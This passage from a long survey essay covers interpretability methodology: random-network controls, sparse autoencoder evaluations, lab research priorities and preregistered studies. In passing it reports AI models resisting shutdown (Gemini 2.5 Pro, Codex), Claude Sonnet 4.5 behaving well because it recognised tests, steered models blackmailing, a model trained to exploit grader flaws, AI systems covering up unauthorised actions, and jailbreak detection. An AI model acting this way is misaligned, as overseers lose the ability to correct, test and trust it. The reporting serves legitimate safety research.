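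In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) rejected the word "illusion". They had developed the method that Makelov and colleagues used to find the directions, and they regard dormant pathways as facts about a network that a good method should be able to discover. They also argue that a correct explanation can have a disconnected part, since ordinary inputs change activations in directions that later layers ignore. For example, Makelov and colleagues consider unit 3's direction in the toy network genuine, but when Wu, Geiger and colleagues removed its disconnected part, patching along the rest had only 20% of the original effect.

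That figure depends on the direction's length. Removing part of a direction shortens it, and Makelov and colleagues' definition of patching requires restoring the length, which Wu and colleagues did not do. Restoring it brings back the full effect, although Wu and colleagues say it would reduce the effect further. The units become 1, 1.6 and 1.8, and the output is 2 × 1.6 + 1.8 = 5. The illusory direction then also gives 5, because only one direction can affect this network's single output. The toy network is therefore too small for the test to separate a genuine direction from an illusory one.

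Wu and colleagues' objections to the experiments on real models are stronger. The patch in GPT-2 small changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which they interpret as a failure to find anything. They point out that the right name's lead can halve without changing the answer, for instance if its probability falls from 50.5% to 50.25%. Makelov and colleagues had argued that such a shift still matters because several parts of a model often contribute to the same signal. In another experiment, on facts such as the location of the Eiffel Tower, Makelov and colleagues trained a direction on one pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Wu and colleagues say such a direction would probably not work for other facts.

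*Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) compares the effect of changing a learned direction with the effect of replacing all the activations at the same place. It notes that replacing the entire residual stream reduced the lead by 123.6%, and that even the residual stream direction that Makelov and colleagues accept had a larger effect. Having a larger effect than full replacement is therefore a reason to suspect that a direction is illusory, but doesn't prove it.

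Much of the dispute depends on what the researcher is claiming. A dormant pathway can be useful for controlling a model, but it can't explain how the model normally keeps track of names, because it is inactive when the model processes ordinary sentences.

### Four ways an explanation can fail

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) draws on many of these cases to argue that researchers should treat explanations as statistical estimates. It uses "dead salmon" for an explanation that a method finds in a system known to contain no relevant mechanism. Plausible saliency maps from a random network qualify, but the dormant pathway in GPT-2 small does not. The paper distinguishes four kinds of failure:

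- Estimation error: the result depends on the particular sample, random start or settings, or the researcher has not corrected for the number of tests. The salmon's brain activity is an example.
- Misspecification: even the best explanation of the kind the researcher allows fits the network poorly, as might happen if single neurons are the wrong unit.
- Non-identifiability: several incompatible explanations fit the network equally well.
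- Mismatch between measurement and claim: a researcher shows, for example, that a probe can read a concept from a network's activations, and reports that the network computes the concept.

The paper's own demonstration uses a version of BERT with random weights. The researchers gave it 300 sentences from film reviews and looked for correlations between its activations and whether each sentence was positive. They deliberately did not correct for the number of tests, and some correlations were significant at the 5% level. They expect a correction would remove these. But a probe trained on the same activations also predicted sentiment better than chance, and the number of tests does not explain this result. Random layers still pass on some information about which words a sentence contains, and a word like "terrible" is strong evidence of a negative review.

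### Comparing a trained network with random ones

To find out what training adds, a researcher can repeat the whole analysis on a number of random networks, B, and calculate

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high as the trained one) ÷ (B + 1)

If training made no difference, the trained network would be equally likely to take any place in a ranking with B random networks, so its chance of coming first would be 1/(B + 1). This is also the smallest p-value the test can give. With 20 random networks it is 1/21, or about 0.048, so the result is significant at the 5% level only if the trained network beats all of them. A single random network that matches it raises the p-value to 2/21, or about 0.095. With 100 random networks, up to four can match or beat the trained one and the result is still significant, since 5/101 is just under 0.05.

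*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* applied this test to BERT with 100 random networks. Probes predicted sentiment from every layer of the trained model much better than chance, but their accuracy didn't differ significantly from that of probes on the random networks at any layer. When the probes identified parts of speech, such as nouns and verbs, only the middle layers passed the test.

Another experiment used probes on a small Pythia model to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names. The numbers the model assigns to each word before its first layer explained about 45% of the variation, and about 38% after passing through random layers. The trained layers did slightly better than the random ones, and by the final layer the difference was far too large to be due to chance. Comparing the trained model only with guessing would have greatly overstated how much its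 layers added.

Researchers who use this test still need to correct for multiple comparisons. For BERT's 12 layers, a strict correction lowers the threshold to 0.05 ÷ 12, or about 0.0042, which takes at least 239 random networks to reach. Testing each of GPT-2 XL's 307,200 neurons separately would take more than six million. Researchers can use far fewer if they compare the best-scoring neuron in the trained network with the best-scoring neuron in each random one. Each network then contributes only one score, so 20 random networks are again enough.

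A finding that fails the test can still be true. The random transformer's "Wednesday" feature does respond to "Wednesday". A network's design can also produce patterns before any training. Adebayo and colleagues showed that a single layer of random image filters can produce maps that trace edges. BERT may also have learned something about sentiment that these probes missed. Its results improved relative to the random networks in later layers, but not enough to pass the test.

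An explanation can pass the test and still be wrong. The Clock and the Pizza both describe how trained networks add, and both would presumably fit those networks better than random ones, so the test wouldn't show which account is right for a given network. The comparison with N-rays is imperfect, because a random network still receives real text or images, whereas nothing could have produced a spectrum once Robert Wood removed the prism.

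Researchers can get more specific answers by randomizing only part of a network. If they keep the trained word embeddings and randomize the layers, they can see what the trained layers add. They can also randomize a single block of layers, or use a copy of the network from partway through training. According to the paper, some of these comparisons take no more compute than running the model once.

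### When several explanations fit equally well

A larger sample reduces estimation error, but it does not resolve non-identifiability if the rival explanations make the same predictions about everything the researcher measures. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives the example of a network that copies its input (0 or 1) to two units, A and B, and outputs 1 if either unit is 1.

To test a circuit, the researcher sets every unit outside it to 0. A circuit containing only A passes perfectly, as does one containing only B or one containing both. A researcher who prefers the smallest circuit will reject the one containing both, although it is the only complete description. The other two are identical except that one has A where the other has B, so the researcher cannot use simplicity to choose between them.

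Setting A to 1 while the input is 0 rules out the circuit containing only B, because the network outputs 1 and that circuit predicts 0. Setting B to 1 rules out the circuit containing only A in the same way. Wang and colleagues' completeness test had a similar purpose. According to the paper, however, nobody knows in advance which interventions will distinguish the candidate circuits in a large network, where spare pathways may work only in some contexts.

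Research suggests that illusory explanations are common. Méloux and colleagues searched toy networks exhaustively and found many incompatible explanations for the same behaviour, even in random networks. Many incompatible circuits remained even when each had to be both faithful and minimal. Denis Sutter and colleagues proved in 2025 that existing methods for matching a network to a proposed algorithm can, in general, also find a match in random networks. This can happen when the method is very flexible about which combinations of activations stand for each step of the algorithm.

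The circuits that Méloux and colleagues found in language models could be unstable because of estimation error or because several circuits fit equally well. Larger samples should make the circuits more similar in the first case but not in the second. If several circuits fit equally well, the researcher should report all of them.

The paper attributes all the failures it describes to non-identifiability, which seems too broad. Many explanations of neuron 221 fitted the Quora questions, but a second dataset was enough to show that the first explanation was wrong. The problem is more serious when, as with A and B, more evidence of the same kind would never help.

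### Objections to the statistical approach

According to the paper, many of the fixes for these failures so far, such as random baselines and limits on probe complexity, are statistical remedies under other names. This is its response to researchers who may hope that better methods will fix the failures one at a time.

Others believe that a network implements one particular algorithm and that the task is to find it. The paper argues that even if they are right, they still need evidence that singles out that algorithm. Choosing the simplest explanation often helps, but it can't help with A and B. Another proposal is to use statistics only to describe a network's behaviour and avoid causal claims. That works for some questions, but a statement such as "this component carries out this step" is a causal claim.

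On a more practical view, an explanation is good if it helps someone do something. The paper is sympathetic to this view but warns that a test of usefulness can also produce illusory findings if it has no baseline. For example, a tool based on a model's features might identify negative reviews. If it works equally well with a random network, its success is little evidence of what the model has learned.

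### When exploration needs these checks

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* says its framework is not meant for exploratory work, whose purpose is to generate hypotheses. But it doesn't say when an exploratory result becomes a claim that needs testing. Publication is a poor criterion, because other researchers benefit from reading about tentative findings.

How much checking a statement needs should depend on how far it goes beyond what the researcher has seen. "These Quora questions ask about the meaning of songs" only describes a list of sentences, so it needs no further check. "Neuron 221 detects questions about songs" also covers sentences that nobody has examined, so it needs to be tested on other datasets. "BERT learned this during training" needs a comparison with random networks. "BERT uses this neuron to answer questions" needs an intervention, along with a check that the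 intervention hasn't activated a dormant pathway.

Researchers doing exploratory work should still check their methods early. Adebayo and colleagues recommend checking a method before relying on it in practice, and the same advice applies before spending a month browsing its output. The check doesn't require a significance test, because results from even one random network can show whether the method produces attractive patterns when the network has learned nothing.

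Bennett and colleagues likewise accept that brain researchers can use a lenient threshold to choose a region to study, provided that they then test that region on separate data.

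## Sparse autoencoders, wasted effort and limits on open-ended projects

Many researchers spent far longer than a month browsing the output of sparse autoencoders (SAEs) before careful comparisons with simpler methods appeared. Interest rose sharply in October 2023, when Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity* reported that an SAE had split a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features, for things such as DNA sequences, legal language and Hebrew text. People found these features much easier to interpret than the neurons. By April 2024, the main goals of Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team were to scale SAEs to larger models and to do more basic research on them.

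The team hoped that SAEs would let researchers translate any activation into a short list of readable concepts. It judged progress by reconstruction error, which is how much worse the model predicts text when the SAE's reconstructions replace the original activations, and by sparsity, which is how few features the SAE uses at a time. Using more features lowers the error, so researchers compared SAE designs at the same sparsity.

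Neither number measures whether the features are the ones the model uses. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) later tested SAEs on artificial data with known features, and the SAEs recovered only 9% of them.

### Detecting harmful requests

In March 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, from the same Google DeepMind team, reported how well SAEs had detected when a user asks a chat model for help with something harmful. They reasoned that if SAEs were ever going to be useful for something as hard as recognizing a deceptive model, they should already be competitive at an easier practical task like this one. Users can disguise harmful requests with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals, for instance by asking it to play a character.

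The team trained its detectors on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 unfamiliar ones, which came from different collections and used different jailbreaks. Some prompts in both sets only looked harmful, so a detector that relied only on alarming words would misclassify them. For example, the user might quote a dangerous request and ask how many words it contained (in the training set) or ask the model to repeat it in capitals (in the unfamiliar set).

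The simplest detector was a linear probe, which takes a weighted sum of the model's activations. The alternative was a probe that used only one or a few SAE features. Smith and colleagues expected the linear probe to do better on familiar kinds of prompt. They thought the SAE probe might do better on unfamiliar ones, because a probe with only a few meaningful features is less likely to pick up accidental patterns in its training data.

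They scored each probe by the probability that it would rank a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, so guessing would score 0.5. The linear probe scored 1.0 on familiar prompts and just over 0.999 on unfamiliar ones. A single SAE feature could not fit the training prompts. About 20 features together fit them and did well on new prompts of the same kinds, but did distinctly worse on the unfamiliar set. This was the opposite of what the team had predicted.

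The original SAEs had learned from ordinary text, so Smith and colleagues then trained them further on conversations. This closed only about half of the gap. They also trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction of the activations. Compared with a probe on the original activations, it scored 0.0018 lower on familiar test prompts and 0.048 lower on unfamiliar ones, so the SAE was discarding information relevant to the task.

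The reason the SAE probes failed is less clear. Harmful intent may not be a combination of a few simple concepts, in which case even a perfect SAE would not isolate it. The SAEs may also have learned the right concepts badly, which better training could fix. Or they may have represented accidental patterns just as well as relevant ones, so the probe was no more likely to use the relevant ones. In hindsight, the team was no longer sure that even an ideal SAE should have outperformed the linear probe. The result is therefore weak evidence about the theory behind SAEs, but someone who needs a detector can still conclude that the linear probe works better and takes less compute.

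Because a single task could have been a poor test, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, ran a similar comparison on many different datasets. SAE probes sometimes won on a single dataset, but combining them with other methods did not consistently beat combining the other methods alone. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, they described these results as substantially more negative than those they had posted a few months earlier. Two of the researchers also worked on the harmful-intent study, so the two results are not fully independent.

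Other groups reported disappointing results when they used SAEs to make a model forget something, steer its behaviour or detect deception. Smith and colleagues were more concerned that, after so much work, researchers had found few tasks on which SAEs clearly beat simpler methods than they were about any one failure, none of which they considered decisive. They lowered the priority of basic SAE research and suggested that the field had put too much effort into it, but they kept SAEs as a tool and expected them to remain useful in some situations.

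### Where SAEs still helped

One of those situations came up during the harmful-intent study. When Smith and colleagues looked for the SAE features that best separated harmful from harmless prompts, one of the best seemed to detect question marks. Only the harmless prompts contained questions, so a probe could have done well by recognizing punctuation. The team removed this and other accidental differences before the final comparison.

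This discovery also helped the linear probe, which might otherwise have learned the same accidental patterns and done worse on unfamiliar prompts. The scores therefore understate how useful the SAEs were. However, Kantamneni and colleagues found such problems about as well without SAEs, by looking at the texts that a linear probe responded to most strongly.

SAEs have also revealed things researchers were not looking for. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) describes a project by Oscar Obeso and Javier Ferrando, who were using SAEs to study why models make up facts. They found features that seemed to be active only when the model had information about the person or thing under discussion, and others that were active only when it had none. By changing these features, they could make a model invent an answer where it would normally respond "I don't know",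 or respond "I don't know" to an easy question. A researcher who searched for directions that disrupt a model's answers in this way could find many. These features are more interesting because Obeso and Ferrando found them without using answering or refusing as a search criterion.

The best-known evidence in favor of SAEs is probably a blinded exercise that Samuel Marks and colleagues ran in 2025. They trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective of getting high scores from the automated systems that grade answers during training, even by exploiting those systems' known flaws. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing the objective. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data all found it. Their methods included SAEs, attempts to provoke revealing answers and searches of the training data. The fourth team, which could only prompt the model, did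 not find the objective.

The blinding rules out one important source of confirmation bias, because the investigators didn't know the answer and so couldn't steer their interpretation toward it. But the exercise can't show how much SAEs contributed. The successful teams had both the weights and the training data, and a small fraction of the documents in that data were obviously suspicious. Google DeepMind considers the exercise great work but notes that some solutions amounted to a sophisticated search for those documents, which might not work in a real case.

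The Google DeepMind team concluded that SAEs are powerful for discovering the unexpected, but that a researcher who already knows what to look for should train a probe on examples of it. Anthropic's researchers still use SAEs, and its *Circuits Updates* (June 2026) called them a valuable tool.

### How much of the effort was wasted?

The work on SAEs was not all wasted, since it produced some reliable findings and some better questions. Researchers learned that the method works on large models, found features for familiar people and things, and identified specific faults that later SAE designs could try to correct. Other teams can also use the negative results to avoid building an SAE when a linear probe would do.

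The clearest waste was in the work on reconstruction error. Google DeepMind's researchers spent much of 2024 on SAEs and reduced this error, but they could not say how low it needed to be or what a given improvement would make possible. They say they learned little in the first six months after *Towards Monosemanticity* about whether SAEs could provide the readable representation they wanted. They think they could have progressed much faster if they had measured progress on practical tasks.

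About 17 months passed between *Towards Monosemanticity* and the harmful-intent results. The comparison needed fewer than 9,000 prompts and a standard type of probe. Suppose a comparison takes two weeks and has a 10% chance of leading a team to abandon a project that would otherwise take another 50 weeks. It saves five weeks on average, more than twice the time it takes. The delay probably wasted more time than in this example, because several teams were doing similar work at the same time.

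An early comparison can also end a good project by mistake. The first SAEs might have failed for reasons that a year of development would fix, and Smith and colleagues say it is extremely hard to distinguish a fundamental fault from a fixable one. But instead of giving up after a poor early result, a team can scale back the project, investigate why the method failed and repeat the test on the next version. Repeating the test would at least show whether lower reconstruction error was making the method more useful.

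Comparing SAEs with a probe would not have shown whether a feature comes from training, since testing that requires a random-network control. It also would not have shown whether neurons need to be separated into features at all. Cammarata disputes that they do.

### Nanda's stages of research

Neel Nanda, who leads the Google DeepMind team, had supervised more than 20 papers when he described his research process in 2025. After choosing a problem, a researcher goes through three stages, which Nanda calls exploration, understanding and distillation.

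The aim of exploration is to gain information. The researcher may begin with a question as vague as what changes when a language model learns to chat. Nanda recommends running many quick experiments, plotting the data in different ways and keeping a document of interesting results. The researcher should often ask whether they are still learning enough for the time they spend. Nanda thinks new researchers often get stuck at this stage because they believe they should already have a hypothesis, and feel they are failing when they don't.

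The understanding stage begins when the researcher can write down a specific hypothesis, such as that a chat model stores a summary of the user's message at the marker that ends the message, and say what evidence would count against it. A good experiment at this stage gives different results depending on which of several plausible hypotheses is true. Nanda advises researchers to look for other explanations, compare their method with strong, simple ones and check for bugs. They may have to return to exploration if the results are strange or the hypothesis makes little sense.

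In distillation, the researcher reduces the findings to a few claims and gathers enough evidence to persuade a sceptic. Nanda considers writing part of the research because people often notice missing experiments only when they try to explain what they did. He usually tells the people he supervises to start writing a month before a conference deadline.

These stages make it easier to see what kind of evidence a project has so far. But a researcher who moves back and forth between them still has to set aside some prompts for testing.

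### Google DeepMind's rules for exploration

Nanda's stages do not specify how long exploration should last. Google DeepMind's team proposed an answer in December 2025, when it announced that it had given up trying to reverse-engineer networks completely. The team now aims to contribute to the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks. It thinks researchers need frequent practical tests to avoid fooling themselves. Since nobody can experiment on future systems, the team uses proxy tasks, which are measurable tasks on today's models that stand in for the real goal.

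In a focused project, the researcher chooses the goal and the proxy task at the start. The team's main example is Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model showed no misaligned behaviour in a set of safety tests, but it had become much better at recognizing tests and was behaving well in order to pass them. Researchers led by Jack Lindsey found a direction in the model's activations that represented awareness of being tested. When they subtracted it while the model ran, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose from 0% to about 8%. The long-term goal is to stop future models from behaving differently during tests, and the proxy task was to achieve this in Sonnet 4.5.

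The best direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and SAEs did not beat it. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) gives this as a reason to test methods on practical tasks. The increase to 8% needs careful interpretation, because the direction might also have contained something related to bad behaviour. Subtracting it could then have caused the bad behaviour rather than revealed it. Google DeepMind doesn't think this happened but says that researchers must check for it.

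In an exploratory project, the researcher follows their curiosity and looks for a proxy task afterwards. Google DeepMind has three main rules for such projects:

- Start somewhere likely to be useful, such as a model that reasons at length or a real case of bad behaviour.
- Set a time limit in advance. The team aims to know within two weeks whether an idea is working, though it accepts that slower experiments need longer.
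- When the time is up, look for a proxy task that could confirm the finding. If there isn't one, stop, or set one further time limit.

The team also suggests stopping every few days to ask what the main idea is, and discussing the project with an outsider when the time runs out. It does not recommend starting with small networks or GPT-2 small, because they may have peculiarities that large models lack. It would therefore hold most work on modular addition, or on the sentences about Mary and John, to a higher standard.

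Constantin Venhoff and Ivan Arcuschin wanted to know what a model learns when it is trained to reason step by step. They took text written by a reasoning model and compared its predictions for each token with those of the base model it was trained from. The two models usually agreed. Their predictions differed most at the beginning of certain sentences, especially those starting with "Wait", where the reasoning model was about to reconsider an earlier step.

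When they let the base model continue from "Wait", it was fairly good at reconsidering. This suggested that the base model could already backtrack but didn't do so at the right times. To test this, they had the base model write the answers and used the reasoning model only to determine when to backtrack. This recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's advantage.

The experiment confirmed a prediction that could easily have failed, and the result is meaningful to people with no interest in activations. Part of the advantage was still missing, so the experiment does not show that timing explains all of it. A useful comparison would be to make the base model backtrack equally often at random moments. If that worked just as well, the timing would not matter.

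Choosing the proxy task after the discovery also gives a mistaken idea more chances to pass by luck, much like running many statistical tests. Researchers who choose a task this way should therefore report any tasks the idea failed.

A proxy task can also be a poor substitute for the real goal. Google DeepMind gives the example of a lie detector that only detects lies when a model openly writes that it should lie. The detector could do very well on a test full of such admissions but miss a model that deceives more carefully. The team advises researchers to keep looking for differences between the proxy and the goal, and to change the task when they find one.

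Finally, the team recommends trying the simplest methods first. It did this when it investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems. The researchers read the model's written reasoning, which suggested that conflicting instructions had confused it. When they stated in the prompt that shutting down took priority over everything else, the model always complied, so they never needed to examine its activations. The explanation may not cover other models, since Palisade Research later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted shutdown even with the clearer instruction.

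### Lindsey's looser approach

Jack Lindsey also uses practical tasks to confirm findings, but does not find them very helpful during the research. According to Google DeepMind, Lindsey's team of five at Anthropic picks an interesting question or behaviour, then tries whatever seems promising until it understands what is going on.

One such project, led by Christina Lu, began with the question "What is the Assistant?", meaning the character that a chat model plays when it answers users. After a month or two of trying different things without a definite goal, the researchers noticed that the main direction of variation in their data seemed to represent how much the model was acting as the Assistant. This gave them something specific to test, such as whether holding the model at the Assistant end of that direction would make it harder to jailbreak without making it less capable. Google DeepMind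 thinks the project might have gone nowhere if the researchers had looked for a proxy task from the start.

The work on Sonnet 4.5 also started this way. Someone wondered what would happen if they steered the model toward believing it was in real use, and the steered model blackmailed people more often. Google DeepMind therefore uses the same work as an example of both a focused project and Lindsey's looser approach. A project can look much more focused afterwards than it did to the people working on it, as Ampère's did.

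The Sonnet 4.5 case also shows how optimizing for a target can mislead researchers. If they had searched for the direction that caused the most blackmail, they might have found one that just made the model behave badly. They needed to check that the direction suppressed awareness of being tested, then measure blackmail without trying to increase it. The check alone was not conclusive, because several directions stopped the model from mentioning tests but did not lead to blackmail.

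Google DeepMind attributes the success of Lindsey's team to two advantages. The team is among the first to examine new Anthropic models and has access to private training data, so it is likely to find something interesting wherever it looks. Its members also have a good sense of which findings deserve more attention. Google DeepMind accepts these advantages as reasons to relax its rules but thinks most researchers don't have them.

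The first reason is easier to check than the second. People usually recognize good research judgment from successful projects, so they can't easily tell it from luck unless they also count the explorations that led nowhere.

### Do time limits discourage basic science?

Hubel and Wiesel might have found a strict two-week limit frustrating, because the cells they recorded from barely responded for about a month. After two weeks, they could not have learned from any practical task that they were close to a discovery. A single two-week extension would have given them roughly enough time to make it.

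Richard Ngo made a broader version of this objection in a comment on Google DeepMind's post. Ngo argued that open-ended curiosity often drives important scientific contributions, and that researchers who keep asking about practical impact may steer away from such contributions. Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world, especially before they had developed them. Ngo was particularly doubtful about considering only plans expected to produce benefits within ten years.

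Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind replied that incremental work produces the vast majority of the world's progress and can substantially reduce the risks from AI. Ngo later distinguished engineering, which tries to make models safer, from science that could reveal something fundamental about intelligence, and wanted more of that science. The disagreement is partly about whether AI safety needs a fundamental theory. Examples of great discoveries can't settle the question, because they leave out the curious researchers who found nothing, such as those who studied N-rays.

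Members of the Google DeepMind team disagree about how much undirected research the field needs. The team accepts that the biggest discoveries may come from such work and wants some researchers to continue it. But it believes that too many already do, because it is the work many researchers enjoy most. The team also says it is hard to tell how many people are attempting complete reverse engineering.

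The team's rules allow only one extension without a proxy task, but its replies describe the time limit more gently. There, a researcher can treat the limit as a reminder to check in, then continue if there are still ideas or signs of progress. They can also spend two weeks on one approach to a difficult problem and the next two weeks on another. This gentler version would have allowed Hubel and Wiesel to continue, since Kuffler's success with the retina gave them good reason to expect to find something. It is also easier to abuse, because a researcher who enjoys a project can nearly always think of another idea.

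*the pragmatic interpretability trap* (2026) raises a different problem, which is that interpretability methods require a lot of resources and, under the new rules, have to compete with less demanding methods that never look inside the model. The projects that continue may be those that improved a score, even if they explained very little. The SAE results show that this could happen, because a linear probe can detect harmful requests almost perfectly without explaining how the model recognizes them.

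Google DeepMind responds that a proxy task can test understanding. A researcher who claims to know why a model deceives people can predict the smallest change to the prompt that would stop the deception. Simple methods would then be judged on whether they produce correct explanations, and the probe's high score would not help it. This works when an explanation already makes predictions, but it is less useful to a researcher who is still looking for the right concepts. An early test of Faraday's ideas about moving magnets, for example, would have tested a rule he later abandoned.

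A time limit makes most sense when a team can easily start another project and will learn little more by continuing. It makes less sense when building the instrument takes months, or when each failure rules out a real possibility, as Faraday's did. The SAE researchers could have kept their long-term goal and still compared their method with a probe every few months.

### Anthropic's priorities in December 2026

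Anthropic moved in a similar direction a year after Google DeepMind. On 3 December, Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the company's interpretability team had historically focused on fully understanding networks by splitting them into interpretable components and describing how these interact. Over the previous year, the team had shifted substantially toward research that could help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

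One reason is that a model's written reasoning may become less informative. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic therefore wants to improve methods that inspect a model's activations directly. This also limits where Google DeepMind's advice to begin with simple methods applies. Reading Gemini's reasoning was enough to explain why it resisted shutdown, but that approach fails if a model no longer writes down the reasoning that explains its behavior.

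The other pressure comes from recent incidents. AI systems, including Claude, have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. Investigators want to know what a model was "thinking" at the time and which circumstances influenced its decision. Lindsey considers these natural questions for interpretability, and the team has invested heavily in answering them. An incident gives investigators a specific behaviour to explain, so they start with a clearer question than someone browsing SAE features, though they may still have to explore many possible causes.

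The team still does basic research on how models think and how they generalize from their training, partly to predict how a change in training will affect a model's behaviour in new situations. Lindsey also describes new work that studies model cognition at different levels of abstraction, so the team no longer relies mainly on breaking a network into small parts and working upward.

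## Preregistered interpretability studies

A team that chooses its proxy task after a discovery is also choosing what counts as success. Preregistration makes the team set that standard in advance for the hypotheses it covers. Machine learning researchers have experimented with preregistration since a small computer vision trial in 2019, but they have only recently used it in studies of network internals.

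### Preregistration in machine learning

The machine learning conference NeurIPS hosted a pilot workshop on preregistration in December 2020 and a second workshop a year later. According to NeurIPS's *The pre-registration experiment*, researchers submitted papers that described an experiment but contained no results. Reviewers judged the argument and the design, and the researchers ran the experiment only after acceptance. In *The pre-registration workshop*, Albanie, Henriques and colleagues hoped this would make researchers less preoccupied with beating the best existing score. They also wanted negative results published so that other groups would not unknowingly repeat the same experiments.

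The 2020 pilot led to 23 papers, listed in PMLR's *NeurIPS 2020 Workshop on Pre-registration in Machine Learning*. Most were about methods for tasks such as generating video or estimating the position of a hand. Albanie and colleagues called the pilot successful and said people had asked for another. This shows that researchers were interested, but we would need to compare the papers with ordinary ones to find out whether they were more reliable. According to NeurIPS's *MLRC 2026*, the conference has since given an official track to a different reform, a challenge in which researchers try to reproduce published work.

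*Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2023) proposed a version of preregistration for predictive modeling, where researchers can easily reuse test data by accident. *Exploring pre-registration for predictive modeling*, a blog post on the idea, concedes that preregistration cannot guarantee that this won't happen, but suggests that researchers would still catch some mistakes by having to plan the test data in advance.

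Herrmann, Lange and colleagues (2024) argue in *Position* that most machine learning experiments look like hypothesis tests but are exploratory. Researchers typically introduce a method and compare it with older ones on datasets they chose themselves, and they know their own method much better than the older ones. Herrmann and colleagues cite a study of methods for predicting survival times, in which such choices could give almost any method, even a simple baseline, almost any rank.

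They want more exploratory and more confirmatory research, which they see as the ends of a continuum. They say conferences should welcome exploratory work that improves understanding, even if it neither proves a theorem nor raises a score. They also want more replications, and more comparisons of methods by people who did not invent any of them. They consider preregistration important but not sufficient.

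*Best Practices for Empirical Meta-Algorithmic Research* (Eimer, Schäpermeier et al., 2025) cites this work when it advises researchers to decide at the start whether a project is exploratory or confirmatory. Two studies from 2026 combined exploratory and confirmatory research in one project and recorded which results came from each.

### A pronoun rule that models learn and lose

Li and Sreedhar (2026), in *Natural Ungrokking*, trained language models with 11.5 million parameters on either simple children's stories or web text. They tested whether the models predicted "she" or "he" after prompts such as "Sue cried because". "He" is more common overall, so a model has to use the name to predict "she" for Sue. One model trained on web text did this for 94% of new prompts with female names after 925 training steps, but for almost none by step 3,500. It still chose "he" after "Tom cried because",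 and its training text still contained evidence for the rule that the pronoun should match the name. All nine models trained on the stories kept the rule, but none of the nine trained on web text did.

Before reading each set of results, Li and Sreedhar recorded their predictions, measures and passing thresholds in their code repository, which they later released. They predicted, for example, that they could destroy the rule by editing the stories and restore it by adding evidence to the web text.

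The researchers also decided in advance when they would not score a prediction. One measure was the margin by which a model preferred "she" to "he" after girls' names. If this margin never reached a set minimum during training, they would not use it to judge a prediction. They would also give no verdict if an edit to the training text damaged unrelated abilities, because the model might then have lost the pronoun rule through general damage.

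When the researchers changed 64.5% of the relevant pronouns in the stories from "she" to "he", all three models lost the rule, as predicted. But two of the three also got worse at choosing between "a" and "an", so the prediction counted as unscoreable under the second condition.

| Subject of the predictions | Passed | Failed | Unscoreable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early pilot on the amount of training data | 0 | 1 | 0 |
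| Which rules survive in which text | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Public language models | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Theory of how much evidence a rule needs | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Mechanism, mainly the "she"/"he" margin | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Removing evidence for the pronoun rule | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| Adding evidence for the pronoun rule | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Adding the evidence early or late | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Removing evidence for "an" | 3 | 2 | 0 |
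| New kinds of test sentence | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | **22** | **12** | **8** |

Removing evidence had much the effect Li and Sreedhar predicted. When they changed every relevant "she" to "he", all three models lost the rule. They also changed "an" to "a" before vowels at five increasing rates, and average accuracy fell from 96% to 67%, 49%, 29%, 13% and 0%. They had expected most models to keep this rule when half of the cases were changed, but none did.

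Adding evidence did not restore the pronoun rule, even at three times the density found in the stories. One of the three passes in that row was for predicting that a tiny dose would do nothing, so the number of passes is a poor measure of how well the main idea did. Li and Sreedhar then registered a new prediction that the evidence would work if they concentrated it early in training, before the rule collapsed, but this prediction also failed.

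The study's subtitle refers to "asymmetric control" because the same kind of edit can destroy the rule but not restore it. Li and Sreedhar had predicted that it would restore the rule. Without a record of this prediction, they could easily have come to remember the asymmetry as something they had expected.

Preregistration did not prevent Li and Sreedhar from choosing a poor measure. They theorized that a rule survives if the evidence for it outweighs the evidence for a competing habit, and they registered a program to count both. The program recognized only names that the model reads as a single token, and it found no cases involving girls' names in the web text. Both predictions based on its counts failed. A simpler count fits the results better, with 4,547 cases for the pronoun rule and 9,908 for the competing habit, a ratio of 0.46. But Li and Sreedhar noticed this fit only after they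 knew which rules had survived. They plan to test it on 18 further models, which they have trained but not examined.

The findings closest to circuit research came from exploratory analyses. In models that kept the rule, when the preference for "she" was strongest, one attention head in the last layer supplied 75–90% of all the heads' contribution to it. Switching that head off removed nearly all of the preference. Models that lost the rule had no such head. Li and Sreedhar chose these analyses after they knew the registered results, and they labeled them as exploratory.

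Such labels can get lost in a summary. According to the abstract, even evidence at 450 times the level that naturally sustains the rule did not restore it. Li and Sreedhar explain only in the full text that they devised the count behind this figure after the restoration had failed.

### Sealed data and fluid flow

*Readable Is Not Steerable* (Modgil, 2026) studies small networks that process simulated fluid flow rather than language. They raise the familiar question of whether a network has learned physics if a probe can read a physical quantity from its activations.

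In each of three studies, Modgil set test data aside and opened it once, after fixing the hypotheses and decision rules. In the second and third studies, the code would not load the data unless the preregistration was on record and unchanged. Modgil also recorded a digital fingerprint of every trained network beforehand, so that swapping in a better one later would be detectable.

Every result has one of three labels:

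- **Confirmatory:** Modgil fixed the analysis in advance and ran it once on the sealed data.
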